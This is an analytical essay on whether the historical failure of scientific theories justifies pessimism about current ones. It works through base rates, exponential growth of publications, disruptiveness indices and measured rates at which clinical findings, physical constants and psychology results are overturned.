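Suppose scientists in a field have tested 100 theories, 30 of them succeeded, and a false theory has at most a 5% chance of success. We should then expect no more than five false successes, so at least 25 of the 100 theories are probably true. If k is the highest chance of success that a false theory could have, the general rule is

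Pr(T) ≥ Pr(S) − k

In this example, at least 25 of the 30 successful theories, or 83%, would be true. Dyck notes that most successful theories are true whenever the overall success rate is more than twice the success rate of false theories. Realists therefore do not need most theories to succeed, as long as false theories succeed much less often than theories overall.

The method avoids the fallacy, but its answer is very sensitive to k. In the first row of the table, 116 of 1,000 theories succeed. If false theories succeed at most 5% of the time, at least 66 of the 116 successful theories, more than half, must be true. But if the rate could be as high as 12%, we can't infer that any are true, because false theories alone could account for all the successes. Pessimists and realists disagree about this rate, and Nyström accepts that the method does not settle it.

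Dyck adds that historians would need the success rate of all the theories scientists chose to test. The success rate of today's best theories is no substitute, because scientists would not have ranked them among the best if they had failed. Historical records are also incomplete, probably in ways that bias the estimate. If scientists discard clearly inferior theories before testing, the false ones that remain will succeed more often, which makes k larger.

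In a related proposal, Henderson treated the high success rate of science as evidence that scientists' methods favor true theories. Nyström reports that Dyck and another philosopher, Florian Boge, objected that such a bias sets no minimum for the base rate. For example, if scientists were 100 times as likely to select a true theory as a false one, but only one possible theory in a million were true, only about one selected theory in 10,000 would be true.

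*An argument against global no miracles arguments* (Boge 2018) also questions whether the success of other theories in a field is a reason to expect a new one to succeed. According to Nyström, Boge imagines a group of fairly successful weather forecasters in ancient Greece. We would not expect a newcomer to do equally well without knowing whether she shared their methods.

Nyström replies that the group's record is a reasonable guide if we have no information that sets the new theory apart, and that anyone who thinks it is different has to say how. Pessimists could use the same rule to argue that, unless someone gives a reason to think today's successful theories are different, the failure rate of past ones is a reasonable estimate of theirs.

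Boge's other objection concerns fields in which incompatible theories succeed at the same time. His example is nuclear physics, where some successful models assume that the particles in a nucleus interact strongly and others assume that they hardly interact. Suppose a field has 100 theories in five equal groups, and theories from different groups cannot both be true. Then at most 20 are true. If 60 succeed, at least 40 of those are false, so at least half of the false theories succeed.

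Nyström accepts this reasoning but says it counts against the assumption that false theories seldom succeed, not against using past success rates. Historians could use the same reasoning to estimate how often false theories succeed.

### From the old ratio to a prior

Someone who wants to apply a historical ratio to the present does not need to know the base rate for either period, only how much it has changed. If true and false theories are each as likely to succeed as they used to be, Bayes' rule gives

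present odds = past odds × (base odds now ÷ base odds then)

The present and past odds are the number of true theories for each false one among the successful theories of each period. The base odds are the same ratio among all the candidates. In the table, the base odds rise from 20:980 to 600:400, a factor of 73.5. Multiplying the past odds of 18:98 by 73.5 gives the present odds of 540:40 in the last row.

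Much smaller changes would also matter. If Laudan's ratio were correct, a successful theory would have had odds of 1 to 6 of being true, or a probability of about 14%. Doubling the base odds would raise the probability to 25%, and multiplying them by six would raise it to 50%. The historical failure rate can serve as an unadjusted prior for current theories only if the share of true theories among the candidates has stayed about the same. Anyone who thinks that better instruments or the growth of science have increased this share should lower the failure rate, but needs some evidence of how large the increase was.

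A list of theories can include the true one even when the base rate is low. If ten theories offer incompatible answers to a question and one of them is true, the base rate is only 10%. If the base rate is 2%, with ten such theories per question, the truth is on the list for only one question in five. A base rate of 60% would require fewer than two candidates per question on average, since at most one answer to each question can be true. So few candidates may be realistic for theories that scientists have already accepted, but not for the competing proposals in an open dispute.

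## Whether the growth of science makes the old record irrelevant

The failure rate of past theories can mislead if today's theories have much better evidence behind them than the failed ones had. Fahrbach thinks the difference is so great that the old failures no longer count against our best theories. He argues that most scientific work has been done within living memory, and that hardly any of the most successful theories have been replaced in that time.

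### How recent most of science is

Fahrbach measures scientific work by the number of journal articles. Over the past 300 years, the number published each year has doubled every 15 to 22 years. If d is the doubling time, the number per year at time t is

f(t) = a × e^(λt), where λ = ln 2 ÷ d

and a is a constant that cancels out later. Adding up everything published until year T gives

(a ÷ λ) × e^(λT)

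Going back n doubling times divides this total by 2^n. Articles from before that date are therefore 1/2^n of all those published so far, and the share published since is

1 − 1/2^n

For example, the total number of published articles doubled twice between 1970 and 2010, once every 20 years, so three-quarters of all the articles published by 2010 appeared in that period.

| Starting year | Share of articles published from then to 2010, doubling every 20 years | Same, doubling every 22 years |
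|---|---|---|
| 1873 | 99.1% | 98.7% |
| 1918 | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| 1953 | 86.1% | 83.4% |

Scientists published an estimated 2 million articles between 1600 and 1900, and about another million by 1915. The total had reached at least 60 million by 2010, so at least 95% of them appeared after 1915. A similar calculation puts the share published since 1950 above 80%.

Scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when they had done no more than 5% of the scientific work done to date. Fahrbach therefore objects that the list leaves out most of the testing. Seungbae Park objected separately that most theories are missing from it.

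The early share has shrunk further since 2010. Huxiu's *科学"大减速"* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, puts the doubling time of the world's scientific literature at about 12 years but cites no source. If that rate has held since 2010, about 60% of all articles have appeared since then, and at most 2% date from before 1915.

### Measuring time by work

Fahrbach proposes redrawing the timeline of science so that the length of each period is proportional to the work done in it. If work doubles every 20 years and the timeline is a one-meter ruler ending in 2010, the last 20 years take up 50 cm, and everything before 1950 fits into the first 12.5 cm. On an ordinary timeline, the changes in the theory of light look like a regular series that might continue. On this ruler, they all fall in the first 6 cm or so.

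He says that virtually all of our best theories have been stable for the last 50 to 80 years. His examples include:

- the theory of evolution
- the conservation of mass-energy
- the claim that bacteria or viruses cause infectious diseases
- the claim that the brain is a network of neurons
- the claim that sound consists of waves in the air
- the claim that the Earth has had many ice ages.

He challenges pessimists to find more than one or two equally successful theories that scientists accepted during that period and then abandoned.

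The examples are weaker evidence than they look. Fahrbach chose them from theories that scientists still accept, and such a list would contain no failures even if half of the best theories of 1950 had been abandoned. Some are also very modest claims. "Sound consists of waves in the air" has survived every change in physicists' ideas about what air and heat are, because it doesn't depend on what either of them is.

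Measuring a theory's survival by the amount of scientific work done would also have misled physicists in 1905. Scientific work had doubled almost 11 times since Newton published his laws of motion in 1687, so his mechanics had survived more than 99.9% of all the work done by then. Within about 20 years, relativity and quantum mechanics had replaced it as the fundamental theory of motion. A realist can still call Newton's laws approximately true, but anyone in 1905 who took their survival as a sign that the list of fundamental theories was complete would have been wrong.

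### Do more papers mean better tests?

Work matters to Fahrbach's argument because he expects it to produce evidence, and evidence to test theories. In a later paper, Fahrbach, in *Scientific Revolutions and the Explosion of Scientific Evidence*, discusses four things that could break this connection:

- A field may collect masses of data without having a good theory for them to support, as in much of economics.
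- Scientists may lack the computing power to work out what a theory predicts.
- Research may split into many small fields, each with its own theory, so that no theory gets much of the new evidence.
- Scientists seldom set out to test a theory they already accept.

Fahrbach argues that many theories have escaped all four. Computing power has doubled about every two years for half a century. Some theories also apply across a whole discipline, so research in many small fields bears on them. Chemists had recorded 75 million substances by 2013, and each new one was a mild test of the periodic table, since its atoms had to combine in ways the table allows. Fahrbach calls this "testing en passant", because nobody made the substances to test the table. He thinks that a huge number of mild tests adds up to a severe one.

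New instruments can also turn routine measurements into severe tests. Geologists accepted plate tectonics in the 1960s, when measuring the plates' movement still took years. Since the 1980s they have measured it easily with satellite positioning. They wanted details about the plates, but their results would have shown the theory to be false if the plates were not moving.

Bayes' rule supports the idea that mild tests add up, with one important condition. Suppose a theory predicts a result with certainty, and an unlisted rival gives that result a 99% chance. One success hardly changes the odds between them. A thousand independent successes multiply the odds in the theory's favor by

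1 ÷ 0.99^1000 ≈ 23,000

But if the rival predicts exactly the same results, even a billion successes don't change the odds. Successful replacements in physics have usually matched their predecessors' predictions where the predecessors worked well. Two centuries of observations of slow-moving bodies could not distinguish Newton's mechanics from Einstein's. More work provides strong evidence, but only against rivals that disagree with a theory where scientists have looked.

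The variety of research therefore matters more than the amount, and variety seems to have grown more slowly than the number of papers. The information scientist Staša Milojević estimated the variety of topics by counting the different phrases in samples of 10,000 phrases from paper titles. The count rose for most of the twentieth century, though more slowly after the 1970s, and has recently begun to fall slightly. Title phrases are a crude measure of topics, but the result is a reason not to assume that ten times as many papers provide ten times as many kinds of test.

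AI makes the number of papers a worse measure of scientific work. Fahrbach could check it against the number of scientists, which had grown at about the same rate. Now that AI helps to write many papers, each scientist can publish more without making more observations, so measuring work by papers would give too much weight to the most recent years. AI can also help scientists derive predictions and analyze data, which would increase real testing, but a count of papers can't distinguish the two effects. It would be better, though much harder, to count independent measurements that could have contradicted a theory.

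### Which theories are the most successful?

Fahrbach's later papers rely less on the number of articles and more on how successful each theory is. Fahrbach (2011), in *Theory Change and Degrees of Success*, names five indicators of success:

- the amount of scientific work
- the amount of data
- the diversity of the data
- the precision of the data
- the computing power available.

All five were low when scientists held the theories on Laudan's list and are high now. For instance, a Harvard sky survey completed in 1908 measured 45,000 stars, while the automated Sloan Digital Sky Survey has measured hundreds of millions of stars, galaxies and quasars.

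Fahrbach then limits realism to theories with very high success. These have passed a very large and varied set of tests, or some extremely precise ones, without failing any important test. Moderately successful theories have passed fewer and less demanding tests. He claims that practically every theory scientists have refuted was only moderately successful at the time. If so, the past failure rate applies to moderately successful theories and should not be projected onto the most successful ones.

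This definition doesn't mention survival, so the claim could turn out to be false. But the definition is harder to apply to a particular theory, because the indicators describe the state of science at a given time. Fahrbach acknowledges that he judged the refuted theories from such general considerations without examining them individually. This approach could misjudge a theory like Newton's mechanics. Astronomers before 1900 had little data by modern standards, but they used his theory to predict the position of an unknown planet, Neptune, and found it within about one degree of that position.

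Fahrbach also sets aside fundamental physics. Some of its theories are extremely successful, but quantum theory and relativity seem to contradict each other, and some rival interpretations of quantum mechanics make the same predictions. He accepts that such theories may be exceptions to the inference that very successful theories are true. Excluding them is reasonable, but they include many of the most precisely tested theories in science and those for which Kyle Stanford's worry about missing alternatives is most plausible.

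Fahrbach suggests looking for counterexamples in textbooks from the 1960s to the 1980s, meaning theories that scientists have since dropped. He reports that the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield compared seven astronomy textbooks from four decades and found that they largely agreed about the thermal history of the universe. This is a good kind of check, but one topic in seven books is a small sample, and the earliest book appeared after most astronomers had given up the steady-state theory.

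Geology is a more awkward case because most geologists denied that continents move until the 1960s, by which time scientists had done about a fifth of the work that Fahrbach's ruler covers. Fahrbach counts plate tectonics among today's highly successful theories. He would presumably say that the belief in fixed continents was only moderately successful, and Kitcher's point that it contributed little to geologists' successes supports him. But geologists at the time thought they had good reason to reject moving continents, and would not have known that their view belonged in the riskier group.

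Anyone who uses Fahrbach's result today faces the same problem. He says that many theories that scientists consider well established have only moderate success, and allows that reversed clinical findings may justify pessimism about clinical studies. His argument is a good reason to give the catch-all a very low probability when asking whether microbes cause cholera, but it doesn't make the old record irrelevant to a theory that scientists accepted ten years ago based on a few experiments.

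### Could earlier scientists have said the same?

In 2013 Wray objected that earlier generations could have used Fahrbach's argument to defend theories that we now reject. He repeats the objection in a 2018 book chapter, *Pessimism, Optimism, and the Exponential Growth of Science*, where he calls it "hubris" to think today's theories are immune to rejection.

The formula 1 − 1/2^n supports Wray because it doesn't depend on the date. With a doubling time of 20 years, 80% of all scientific work is always less than about 46 years old. A scientist in 1890 could have said that 80% of all work had been done since 1844, and dismissed the failures of the eighteenth century as irrelevant. The argument can't be extended back indefinitely because, as Wray notes a referee pointed out, at some early date there would have been too few successful theories to draw any conclusion from.

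The same argument applies to the future. If growth continued at the same rate until 2100, work done up to 2010 would make up about 4% of the total. Scientists in 2100 could then dismiss our decades of stability for the same reason we are asked to dismiss the theories on Laudan's list. Growth will probably slow before then. The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth* quotes the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who calculated that another hundredfold increase would mean "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog".

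One of Fahrbach's two main answers to Wray is that people in the past could not have made the whole argument, because it also requires a period when the best theories in every field were stable at once. Laudan's examples seem to be spread fairly evenly over the time before 1900, and nobody has identified an earlier period of general stability. If historians confirm this, it is a real difference between 1890 and today.

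The other answer is that the objection assumes what the pessimist was supposed to prove. The reasoning of 1890 failed because scientists later refuted some of the theories it was meant to protect. To conclude that today's reasoning will fail too, one has to assume that today's theories are enough like those of 1890 to be refuted as well. Fahrbach asks us to imagine the year 2200, with hundreds of new kinds of telescope and microscope and the genome of every species decoded. He thinks almost nobody would then expect theories that had passed all the tests of 2200 to fail just because theories from 1850 had failed. So some increase in evidence must be large enough to make old failures irrelevant.

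That seems right, but it doesn't show that the increase so far has been large enough. Fahrbach says that no accepted theory of confirmation can settle this, so both sides have to rely on intuition, and that the burden of proof is on the pessimist. Assigning the burden of proof can settle a debate without giving a probability. Someone deciding how much to spend on looking for a better theory needs that probability, regardless of which side has failed to prove its case.

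Wray does concede that growth weakens the premise of the pessimistic induction. He supposes that the number of theories has grown in step with the number of papers, so that 20% of all theories date from before 1950. He takes 85% of these to have failed, which is close to Laudan's ratio of six to one, and assumes that 4% of later theories have failed too. The total is

0.20 × 85% + 0.80 × 4% = 17% + 3.2% ≈ 20%

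He says that a 20% failure rate hardly supports a pessimistic induction, but he disputes the optimistic conclusion that today's theories will last.

The 4% is an assumption, and the result depends almost entirely on it. It also includes only theories that have failed so far. If x is the share of post-1950 theories that will eventually fail, the overall failure rate is 17% + 0.8 × x.

| Share of later theories that eventually fail | Share of all theories that eventually fail |
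|---|---|
| 4% | 20% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 60% | 65% |
| 85% | 85% |

Because science has grown, old failed theories are a small share of all theories, but we can't infer the failure rate of the rest from that growth.

### Are scientists now less likely to think of alternatives?

Fahrbach's argument is about how well scientists test the theories they have. A larger scientific community might also be better at thinking of new ones. In reply to Kyle Stanford, the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber suggested that a big, well-connected community may find alternatives that its individual members would miss.

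Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that the opposite has happened, because of three changes in how scientists work:

- In the mid-nineteenth century, science became a profession. Wealthy amateurs such as Darwin could pursue any idea they liked, but professionals depend on their colleagues' approval for their income.
- After the Second World War, governments began to fund research mainly through grants. Scientists now have to persuade a panel of experts in the current theories before they start work.
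- More recently, research has moved into large teams. A senior scientist who takes a risk on an unorthodox idea also risks the careers of everyone in the laboratory.

Stanford supports this with several pieces of evidence. In a 1977 experiment, reviewers rated a paper's methods more highly when its results agreed with their own theoretical views. Two-thirds of surveyed applicants to the US National Science Foundation thought it was unlikely to fund risky exploratory research. At the US National Institutes of Health, the median age at which researchers with PhDs won their first major grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received more than half of the agency's competitive awards in 1980 but less than 17% in 2003.

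This is good evidence that the system discourages unorthodox work, but it doesn't measure how many alternatives scientists think of. Fahrbach estimates that there are at least 30 times as many scientists today as in 1900. If each were only a tenth as likely as a scientist in 1900 to develop an unorthodox theory, there would still be three times as many such theories. Stanford accepts that it is hard to compare the effects of size and conservatism. He relies on testimony from scientists and funding officials to argue that conservatism has the larger effect, and people whose applications have been rejected may not be impartial.

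The link between age and originality is also less simple than his grant figures imply. Wang Fang (2026), in *资深科学家的颠覆性成果“更长久”*, reports on a study of about 206,000 scientists with careers of more than 40 years. Their chance of writing a highly disruptive paper, one that later authors cite without the earlier work it drew on, fell as they aged. But their chance of writing one that stayed disruptive rose from about 1% early in their careers to about 2.2% after 40 years. Sam Arts of the University of Leuven found the result somewhat surprising, but warned that a paper's survival in a citation network is not the same as the lasting influence of its ideas.

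Even so, Stanford's argument weakens Fahrbach's. Fahrbach finds few refutations in almost exactly the decades when grant panels have controlled most academic research. We would expect theories to be stable if scientists had found the truth, but also if the funding system had stopped them from looking for alternatives.

### The evidence on disruptive papers

Measurements of how often new research displaces old might help to decide between these explanations. The best-known measure is the CD index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. *Towards Measuring Disruptive Innovation Across Countries* (2026) gives the formula as

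CD = (F − C) ÷ (F + P + C)

Here F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references, C is the number that cite both, and P is the number that cite only its references. If F is 60, C is 20 and P is 20, the index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. A score of 1 means that later papers have stopped citing the earlier work, while −1 means that they always cite the new paper along with it.

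In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that the average index fell sharply between 1945 and 2010. Huxiu puts the fall at 79% to 100%, depending on the field. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists 105 studies of such trends, most of which also found a decline. Some used the wording of patents or the features of cars and phones instead of citations. The exceptions are mostly in young or fast-changing fields, such as AI research after 2014. Park, Leahey and Funk helped write this paper, and its list comes mainly from works that cite four papers on the index, including two of Funk's, so it isn't an independent check.

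Critics argue that the decline comes from faulty data. A paper with no recorded references gets a score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because C and P are both zero. If databases are missing the references of many old papers, those papers will look disruptive. Holst and colleagues give this explanation in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). They checked 100 papers listed as having no references and found that 93 did have some.

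Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the critics' database is the faulty one. They found that a fifth of the entries they could match were not research, and that the critics' sample included 456 *For Dummies* guides. After leaving out every work without references, they still found that average disruptiveness fell by about 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010.

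The reply makes it likely that at least part of the decline is real, but the dispute was still going on in autumn 2026. Curry and Waltman (2026), in *Disruption eruption*, use the dispute to argue for more open data in research on science, and Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 3*, sees signs of a compromise but no full resolution. There is also no agreed score above which a discovery counts as revolutionary. *Which Discoveries Are Paradigm Shifting?* (2026) describes a proposal to count any discovery with a score above zero and more than about seven citations, which would include a great many minor inventions.

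A disruptive paper in this sense need not overturn a theory. A better laboratory method can replace an older one in later papers' references without refuting anything, and a new theory can get a low score if its supporters keep citing the old one. The index is therefore only indirect evidence about how often theories are replaced.

A 2025 study on Wu and colleagues' list bears on Fahrbach's choice to measure the history of science in papers rather than years. It found that the share of papers with a disruption score above zero fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. If refutations of theories followed the same pattern, they would be getting rarer per paper, but their number per year would be steady. A forecast of how many theories will be refuted in the next 50 years should then use the rate per year.

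Large fields may also be slower to take up new ideas. In 2021 Johan Chu and James Evans found that in fields that publish more papers each year, a new paper is less likely ever to become one of the most cited, and the 50 most cited papers are more likely to stay the same the following year. Evans and other colleagues have since studied 7.2 million computer-science papers. According to Popular AI's *Study of 7.2 million papers* (2026), they suggest that big successes in AI draw researchers towards the winning methods and narrow the range of ideas. In fields like these, doubling the number of papers might add very little to the search for alternatives.

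But new ideas at the top of a field could be scarce for several reasons. Ritter's *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (2026) describes a similar disagreement among people who study economic growth. Productivity has grown more slowly than in the 1950s and 1960s, although there are more researchers. The White House science office appears to blame funding agencies and universities, while many economists think that discoveries have become harder to make. Disruptive papers could likewise be rarer because scientists have already found the main truths in their fields, because the remaining ones are hard to reach, or because nobody will pay to look for them. Only the first explanation would lower the probability of the catch-all.

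In a companion paper, *Catastrophism, Uniformitarianism, and a Scientific Realism Debate That Makes a Difference*, Stanford argues that whether growing conservatism should trouble us depends on our position on scientific realism. A system that discourages alternatives to today's theories loses little if those theories are approximately true, but if they are not, it prolongs the error and makes them look more secure than they are.

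## How often published findings are overturned

Published findings, such as drug trial results or measurements of the speed of light, are easier to count and check than theories, because historians disagree about what counts as one theory and when it has failed. Researchers in medicine, psychology and physics have measured how often later work overturns such findings, in many cases with much larger samples than philosophers have collected for theories.

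### Lifetimes and unfinished lifetimes

Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for estimating how long things last when some of them have not ended yet. Doctors use it for patients and engineers use it for machine parts. Its central quantity is the hazard rate, here measured per year. If the hazard rate is a constant h, the share of findings still standing after t years is e^(−ht), and half of them will have failed after

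half-life = ln 2 ÷ h ≈ 0.69 ÷ h

A hazard rate of 2% a year therefore means a half-life of about 35 years.

Findings that have not been overturned when a study ends are "censored". They have lasted at least that long, but nobody knows how much longer they will last. For example, if a historian follows five findings until 2020, any that have not been overturned by then are censored.

| Finding | Published | Outcome by 2020 | Years observed |
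|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1980 | Failed in 1990 | 10 |
| B | 1990 | Failed in 2010 | 20 |
| C | 1980 | Still standing | 40 |
| D | 2000 | Still standing | 20 |
| E | 2010 | Still standing | 10 |

Two failures in 100 years of observation give a hazard rate of 2% a year. If the historian averaged only the completed lifetimes, those of A and B, findings would seem to last just 15 years. The share of findings that failed, two in five or 40%, is also misleading because it depends on the closing date. In 2005 it would have been one in four.

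Dividing failures by years of observation assumes that the hazard rate stays constant as findings age, but the rate may fall if the weakest findings fail first.

### Famous clinical studies

The best-known measurement of this kind is by the epidemiologist John Ioannidis. Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, looked at 49 studies of treatments that appeared in leading journals between 1990 and 2003 and had more than 1,000 citations each. He compared each one with other research that was better controlled or had a similar or larger number of patients. Of the 49 studies, 45 had claimed that a treatment worked:

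- Later research found that the treatment did not work in 7 cases (16%).
- It found a much smaller, briefer or less widely applicable benefit in another 7 (16%).
- It confirmed the result in 20 cases (44%).
- Nobody had done a comparable study in the other 11 (24%).

One of the contradicted studies followed about 48,000 nurses and found 44% fewer cases of coronary heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause. A later randomized trial, which assigned patients to treatments by chance, found that a combination of two hormones raised the risk of the disease by 29%.

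The seven contradicted studies concerned only four treatments. Three were about vitamin E and two about hormone therapy, so the seven failures were not all independent.

Censoring had a large effect on the results, because there had been less time to check the newer trials. Later research had contradicted or weakened the findings of 8 of the 23 randomized trials from 1990 to 1995, but only 1 of the 16 more recent ones, though the newer trials may also have been better.

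The publication dates allow a rough estimate of the half-life. By 2004 the 45 studies had been in print for a total of about 430 years. Seven contradictions in that time give a hazard rate of about 1.6% a year and a half-life of about 43 years. Counting each contradicted study's years only up to its contradiction would make the half-life somewhat shorter. With only seven contradictions, the data are compatible with a half-life of anywhere from about 20 to 100 years.

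How often a study is cited may also affect the rate. Ioannidis matched each study with a less cited one from the same journal and year. Later research had contradicted only 2 of the 38 less cited studies with positive results (5%), though the difference from the more cited studies could be due to chance.

Ioannidis adds that the later studies were not necessarily right, because they sometimes involved different kinds of patients. Scientists do not always accept a contradiction. Tatsioni (2007) examined how articles continued to defend the benefits of vitamin E for the heart after large trials had found none.

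Fahrbach uses Ioannidis's results to illustrate a pessimistic induction limited to one field. Nearly a third of the famous clinical results did not hold up, so one might infer that at least the same share of the remaining clinical studies will also fail. However, the remaining studies include some that later research has confirmed, and these should be less likely than average to fail. The inference applies better to studies that nobody has checked. Of the 34 that researchers did check, 14 (41%) had problems. This figure may be too high for the unchecked studies because, as Ioannidis notes, researchers sometimes consider the original evidence so strong that repeating the trial would be unethical.

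### Liver disease and systematic reviews

Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, followed ordinary findings for much longer. They collected 474 conclusions about cirrhosis and hepatitis from articles published between 1945 and 1999. In 2000, experts judged 60% of them still true, 19% obsolete and 21% false. According to Clough's *Keeping up with medical ‘truth’*, "obsolete" meant still true but no longer useful. Poynard and colleagues estimated the half-life of truth at 45 years.

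A constant hazard rate with that half-life would leave 73% of conclusions standing after 20 years and 46% after 50. But about 86% of conclusions from individual studies lasted 20 years, and Clough gives an overall figure of 26% after 50 years. The hazard rate was therefore low at first and much higher later.

The high failure rate may be due to the state of medicine in the 1940s, not to the age of the conclusions. Only conclusions from before 1950 could have been 50 years old when the experts judged them, and nobody had yet identified a hepatitis virus when those articles appeared.

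Poynard and colleagues expected conclusions from better studies to last longer, but found no clear advantage. Conclusions from randomized trials survived about as well as those from other studies. Ioannidis, by contrast, found problems in 5 of 6 nonrandomized studies but only 9 of 39 randomized trials. He suggests that famous nonrandomized studies attract more challenges than ordinary ones.

Whether a conclusion was positive or negative made a bigger difference. Among randomized trials of liver treatments, an estimated 68% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with 14% of positive ones. If most new treatments do little, concluding that a treatment doesn't work will usually be safer than concluding that it does.

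In a third study, *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) found a much shorter lifetime. They followed 100 systematic reviews, which combine the results of all the relevant trials of a treatment, and looked for new evidence important enough to justify an update. Such evidence could change the statistical significance of a result, change the size of an effect by at least 50%, or reveal a harm or limitation that would affect doctors' decisions.

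Such evidence appeared for 57 of the reviews, and the median time until it did was 5.5 years. That is equivalent to a hazard rate of about 13% a year, eight times the rate for the conclusions about liver disease. For 7 reviews, the new evidence already existed on the day of publication.

The two studies don't conflict, because a review can need an update without being wrong, for example when a drug still works but turns out to have a serious side effect. How soon a review goes out of date also depends on how fast research moves. Reviews about the heart and circulation went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others, perhaps partly because researchers run so many trials in that field. Fahrbach's proposal to measure time by the amount of scientific work would adjust for this kind of difference.

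### Treatments already in use

Other researchers start with trials of practices that doctors already use. A "medical reversal" occurs when such a trial finds that a practice is no better than an older or simpler one. For example, stroke guidelines recommended long compression stockings to prevent blood clots in the legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10% of those who wore stockings and 10.5% of those who didn't developed clots, and the stockings caused more harm.

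*A decade of reversal* (2013), by Vinay Prasad and colleagues, reviewed ten years of articles in one leading medical journal. HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common* reports that 363 of the articles tested standard care. Of these, 146 (40%) reversed it, 138 (38%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive.

Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, extended the search to 3,017 randomized trials and found 396 reversals, or 13% of the trials. However, 1,373 of the trials tested new practices, which could not be reversed because they were not yet established. Among the other 1,644, the rate was 24%. Systematic reviews agreed with 209 of the reversals. For the rest, the reviews were inconclusive or did not exist.

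The same approach gives a lower rate for cancer treatment. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis of high-impact oncology* counts 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or 13%.

These figures cover only the medical practices that researchers chose to test, so they don't measure the share of all practices that do not work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 established practices are useless. If researchers are good at spotting useless practices, they might test 40 of those and 60 of the 900 useful ones. They would then reverse 40% of the practices they tested, although only 10% of all practices are useless.

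Guidelines include many practices that nobody has singled out for testing. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* compares successive editions of 129 guidelines from 1990 to 2019. In only 10 of them, a later edition advised against something that an earlier one had recommended, without offering a replacement. But this method misses useless practices that no one has tested and those that doctors replaced with something better. The true share of mistaken practices could therefore be well above the rate in guidelines and well below the rate in trials.

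### Physical constants

Physicists publish measurements with a margin of error, so one can check how often later results fall outside it. In 1986 Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff did this for fundamental constants such as the speed of light. They used a "surprise index", which *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) describes as the share of new results that are more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old result. The index would be 2% if the new results followed the normal distribution implied by the old ones, but Henrion and Fischhoff found values between about 10% and 40%.

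Shlyakhter and others later studied several large sets of measurements and forecasts. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, the results fitted a distribution in which about 25% of physical and environmental measurements miss by more than two standard deviations, instead of the expected 5%. For forecasts of population and energy use, the figure was nearly 50%.

The largest check covers about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, took every pair of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty:

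z = |x₁ − x₂| ÷ √(u₁² + u₂²)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the measurements and u₁ and u₂ are their reported uncertainties. A z above 5 should occur less than once in a million pairs if the errors follow a normal distribution.

| Measurements | z above 2 | z above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
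| Fundamental constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |

By this measure, medical researchers are about as good as physicists at judging their uncertainty. Measurements of fundamental constants disagree more often than other measurements in physics, despite the constants' importance. But Bailey's data included only seven constants, and extreme disagreements were less common without Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure.

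Even these figures may understate the errors. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published further apart, perhaps because physicists look harder for mistakes when a result is unexpected. Between 1935 and 1941, for instance, measurements of the speed of light converged on a value about 17 kilometers per second too low.

### Repeating the experiments

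Replication projects reduce the problem of selective testing by choosing a group of findings and repeating them. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration published replications of 100 psychology studies. While 97% of the original studies reported statistically significant results, only 36% of the replications did.

Bailey also applied a different standard. Of the 87 pairs whose measurements could be compared, 27 (31%) differed by more than two standard deviations. This standard gives a lower rate because a small study can produce a result that is too uncertain to be significant but still compatible with the original. Some researchers now use both standards. Gonçalves da Costa, Neves and Amaral (2024), in *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, check whether a replication found a significant effect in the same direction and whether its margin of error overlaps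 with the original's.

An effect can also be real but much smaller than it first seemed. *Replication Validity of Initial Association Studies* covers research on 12 psychiatric, neurological and other diseases. In 256 cases, the first study of an association and a later meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of many studies) both found a significant effect in the same direction. In 150 of these (59%), the first study overstated the effect by more than half. A historian who asked only whether the association was real would count all 256 as successes.

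### Why the rates have no useful average

| Source | What the researchers followed | What counted as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ioannidis | 45 famous clinical studies, for up to 14 years | Later research found no benefit | 16% |
| Poynard and colleagues | 474 conclusions about liver disease, for up to 55 years | Experts judged the conclusion false | 21% |
| Shojania and colleagues | 100 systematic reviews from 1995 to 2005 | New evidence justified an update | 57% |
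| *A decade of reversal* | 363 tests of standard care | Practice no better than a lesser one | 40% |
| Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 1,644 trials of established practices | Practice no better than a lesser one | 24% |
| Hammitt and Shlyakhter, on Henrion and Fischhoff | Successive measurements of constants | New value over 2.3 standard deviations away | 10–40% |
| Bailey, on the psychology replications | 87 pairs of studies | Results over two standard deviations apart | 31% |

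The rates in this table range from 10% to 57%, but their average would be meaningless. Some are shares of all the findings in a sample, while others are shares of the tests that researchers chose to run. The periods of observation also differ, and the trials of established practices have none because nobody recorded how long doctors had been using each practice.

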